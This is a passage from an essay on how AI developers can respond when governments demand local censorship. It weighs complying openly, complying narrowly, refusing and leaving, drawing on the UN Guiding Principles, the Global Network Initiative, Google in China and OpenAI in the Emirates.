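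The study covers what models say in different languages, while the Oversight Board used only English and varied the country. A developer can check for both effects with the method she used for wives and husbands. She asks for the same flyer about matched leaders in two countries, in English and in the local language, and counts the refusals. If the model makes one flyer but not the other, she should be able to give a reason beyond the leader's willingness to punish people.

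### Complying, refusing or leaving

When a government asks for local limits, companies usually start with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 23, companies should obey applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. If a national law makes it impossible to do both fully, they should honour the principles of human rights as far as they can and be able to demonstrate their efforts. Principle 23 doesn't require companies to break the law, but a legal requirement alone doesn't fully justify what they do.

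The Global Network Initiative put this into practice for internet companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors, after several scandals in China. In the worst, Yahoo gave the authorities account information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison. Members ask governments to put demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the official responsible. They interpret demands narrowly, seek changes to those that conflict with human rights, challenge some in court, and tell users what they have restricted. Outside assessors review their conduct. Asking for a written legal basis also helps reveal whether a ministry is relying on a law or only claims to speak for the culture.

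A company that decides to comply can do so openly. When Google launched a censored search engine in China in 2006, it put a notice on pages from which it had removed results. Users who see such a notice know there is something to look for, and the notice may embarrass the government a little. Some governments don't allow even a notice. India's rules for blocking online content, for instance, require strict confidentiality about requests. Under such rules, a company that has promised to announce every omission would have to break either its promise or the law.

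Complying narrowly means restricting only what the law covers, and only in the country that passed it. In 2020 Facebook complied with an order to block a group of more than a million members that discussed the Thai monarchy, but it blocked the group only for people in Thailand and said it would contest the order. The Oversight Board regards blocking by location as less restrictive than removing content everywhere. Blocking by location is harder with an AI model, because every country may share the same one. A developer can apply a filter or an instruction only to users in one country, but fine-tuning the shared model would extend the restriction to other countries. A filter that blocks insults to a king may also block a news report about someone's trial for insulting him, so the company has to test for such mistakes.

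Refusal can work, but users may lose access to the service in the meantime. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 after the site declined to remove passages that linked the state to jihadist groups in Syria. People in Turkey lost the whole encyclopedia for nearly three years. They got it back uncensored after the Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression. This outcome depended on a court willing to rule against the government, which a company can't count on everywhere.

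In January 2010, after hackers had tried to read the email of human-rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. That March it began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site, and the authorities later blocked most Google services. Google's decision to leave ended its part in the censorship, but left Chinese users with search engines that obeyed the state more fully. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should consider this kind of harm before ending a relationship.

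These options lead to different answers for each request in the ministry's letter. The assistant doesn't need to encourage unmarried couples to live together, so the developer can grant that request, provided the assistant still answers couples who ask about their legal position. She can obey the gambling law, which probably meets the human-rights test of necessity and proportionality that she applied to other adaptations. The ban on jokes about the president doesn't meet that test, so she should ask for the law in writing and contest it if there is one. If she loses and decides to stay, she can block the jokes only in that country, with a notice, and still let the assistant explain what the president has done.

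The Saudi charity would have less room to compromise. If a ministry asked it not to criticise guardianship, its assistant could just describe the law and tell users that this was because of an official restriction. If the ministry wanted the assistant to say that adult women still need permission to travel, the charity should refuse, because the claim is false and might lead a woman to stay at home. A demand for users' names would be worse, and a good reason to shut the service down and delete the logs.

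### The argument from access

OpenAI defends obeying local law as a way to give everyone access to AI. Losing access would hurt users. The figure in Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* is the company's own estimate for Emirates residents aged 18 to 34, and OpenAI hasn't published a survey to support it. Most of these users presumably want help with study or work and seldom ask about the royal family. If OpenAI left over a ban on political jokes, they would be no freer to criticise the government. A student would lose her tutor, and a woman with a question about contraception might lose the only source she could consult in private.

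The argument for staying in a country and accepting its limits is strong when a restriction is narrow and users can see it, but much weaker when the restriction is hidden. A student who knows that her assistant can't discuss a subject may look elsewhere, but one who receives the official account with no sign that anything is missing has no reason to. The people harmed by the restriction are also different from those who benefit when the assistant stays. Millions get help with their homework, while the few who need to describe a prison or organise a protest get no useful help or, worse, get persuasive answers that support the government. A decision based only on the number of users helped would nearly always be to stay, however badly the restriction affected those few.

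The threat of losing access may also be less serious than it seems. Governments want these products for their own offices, schools and oil companies. According to Gulf News, the Emirates' state oil company has made ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool available to 40,000 people. A government that depended so heavily on a product would hurt itself by banning it, which gives the company some bargaining power. Albergotti notes that users who dislike a censored chatbot may also turn to open models that run on their own devices. Those models are often weaker and take some skill to set up, so they would only partly replace a chatbot that was withdrawn.

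But a company's bargaining power can shrink once it has put money and equipment into a country. OpenAI's models can now run on computers inside the Emirates, which Gulf News reports is the third region to offer this, after the United States and Europe. Many customers want local processing because it can keep sensitive records out of foreign hands, but it also puts the machines, and perhaps the data on them, within reach of the local courts and police. A company should therefore agree with the government on what it will refuse before it builds there, and publish the terms so that the next government to ask can't claim that another country got a better deal in private.
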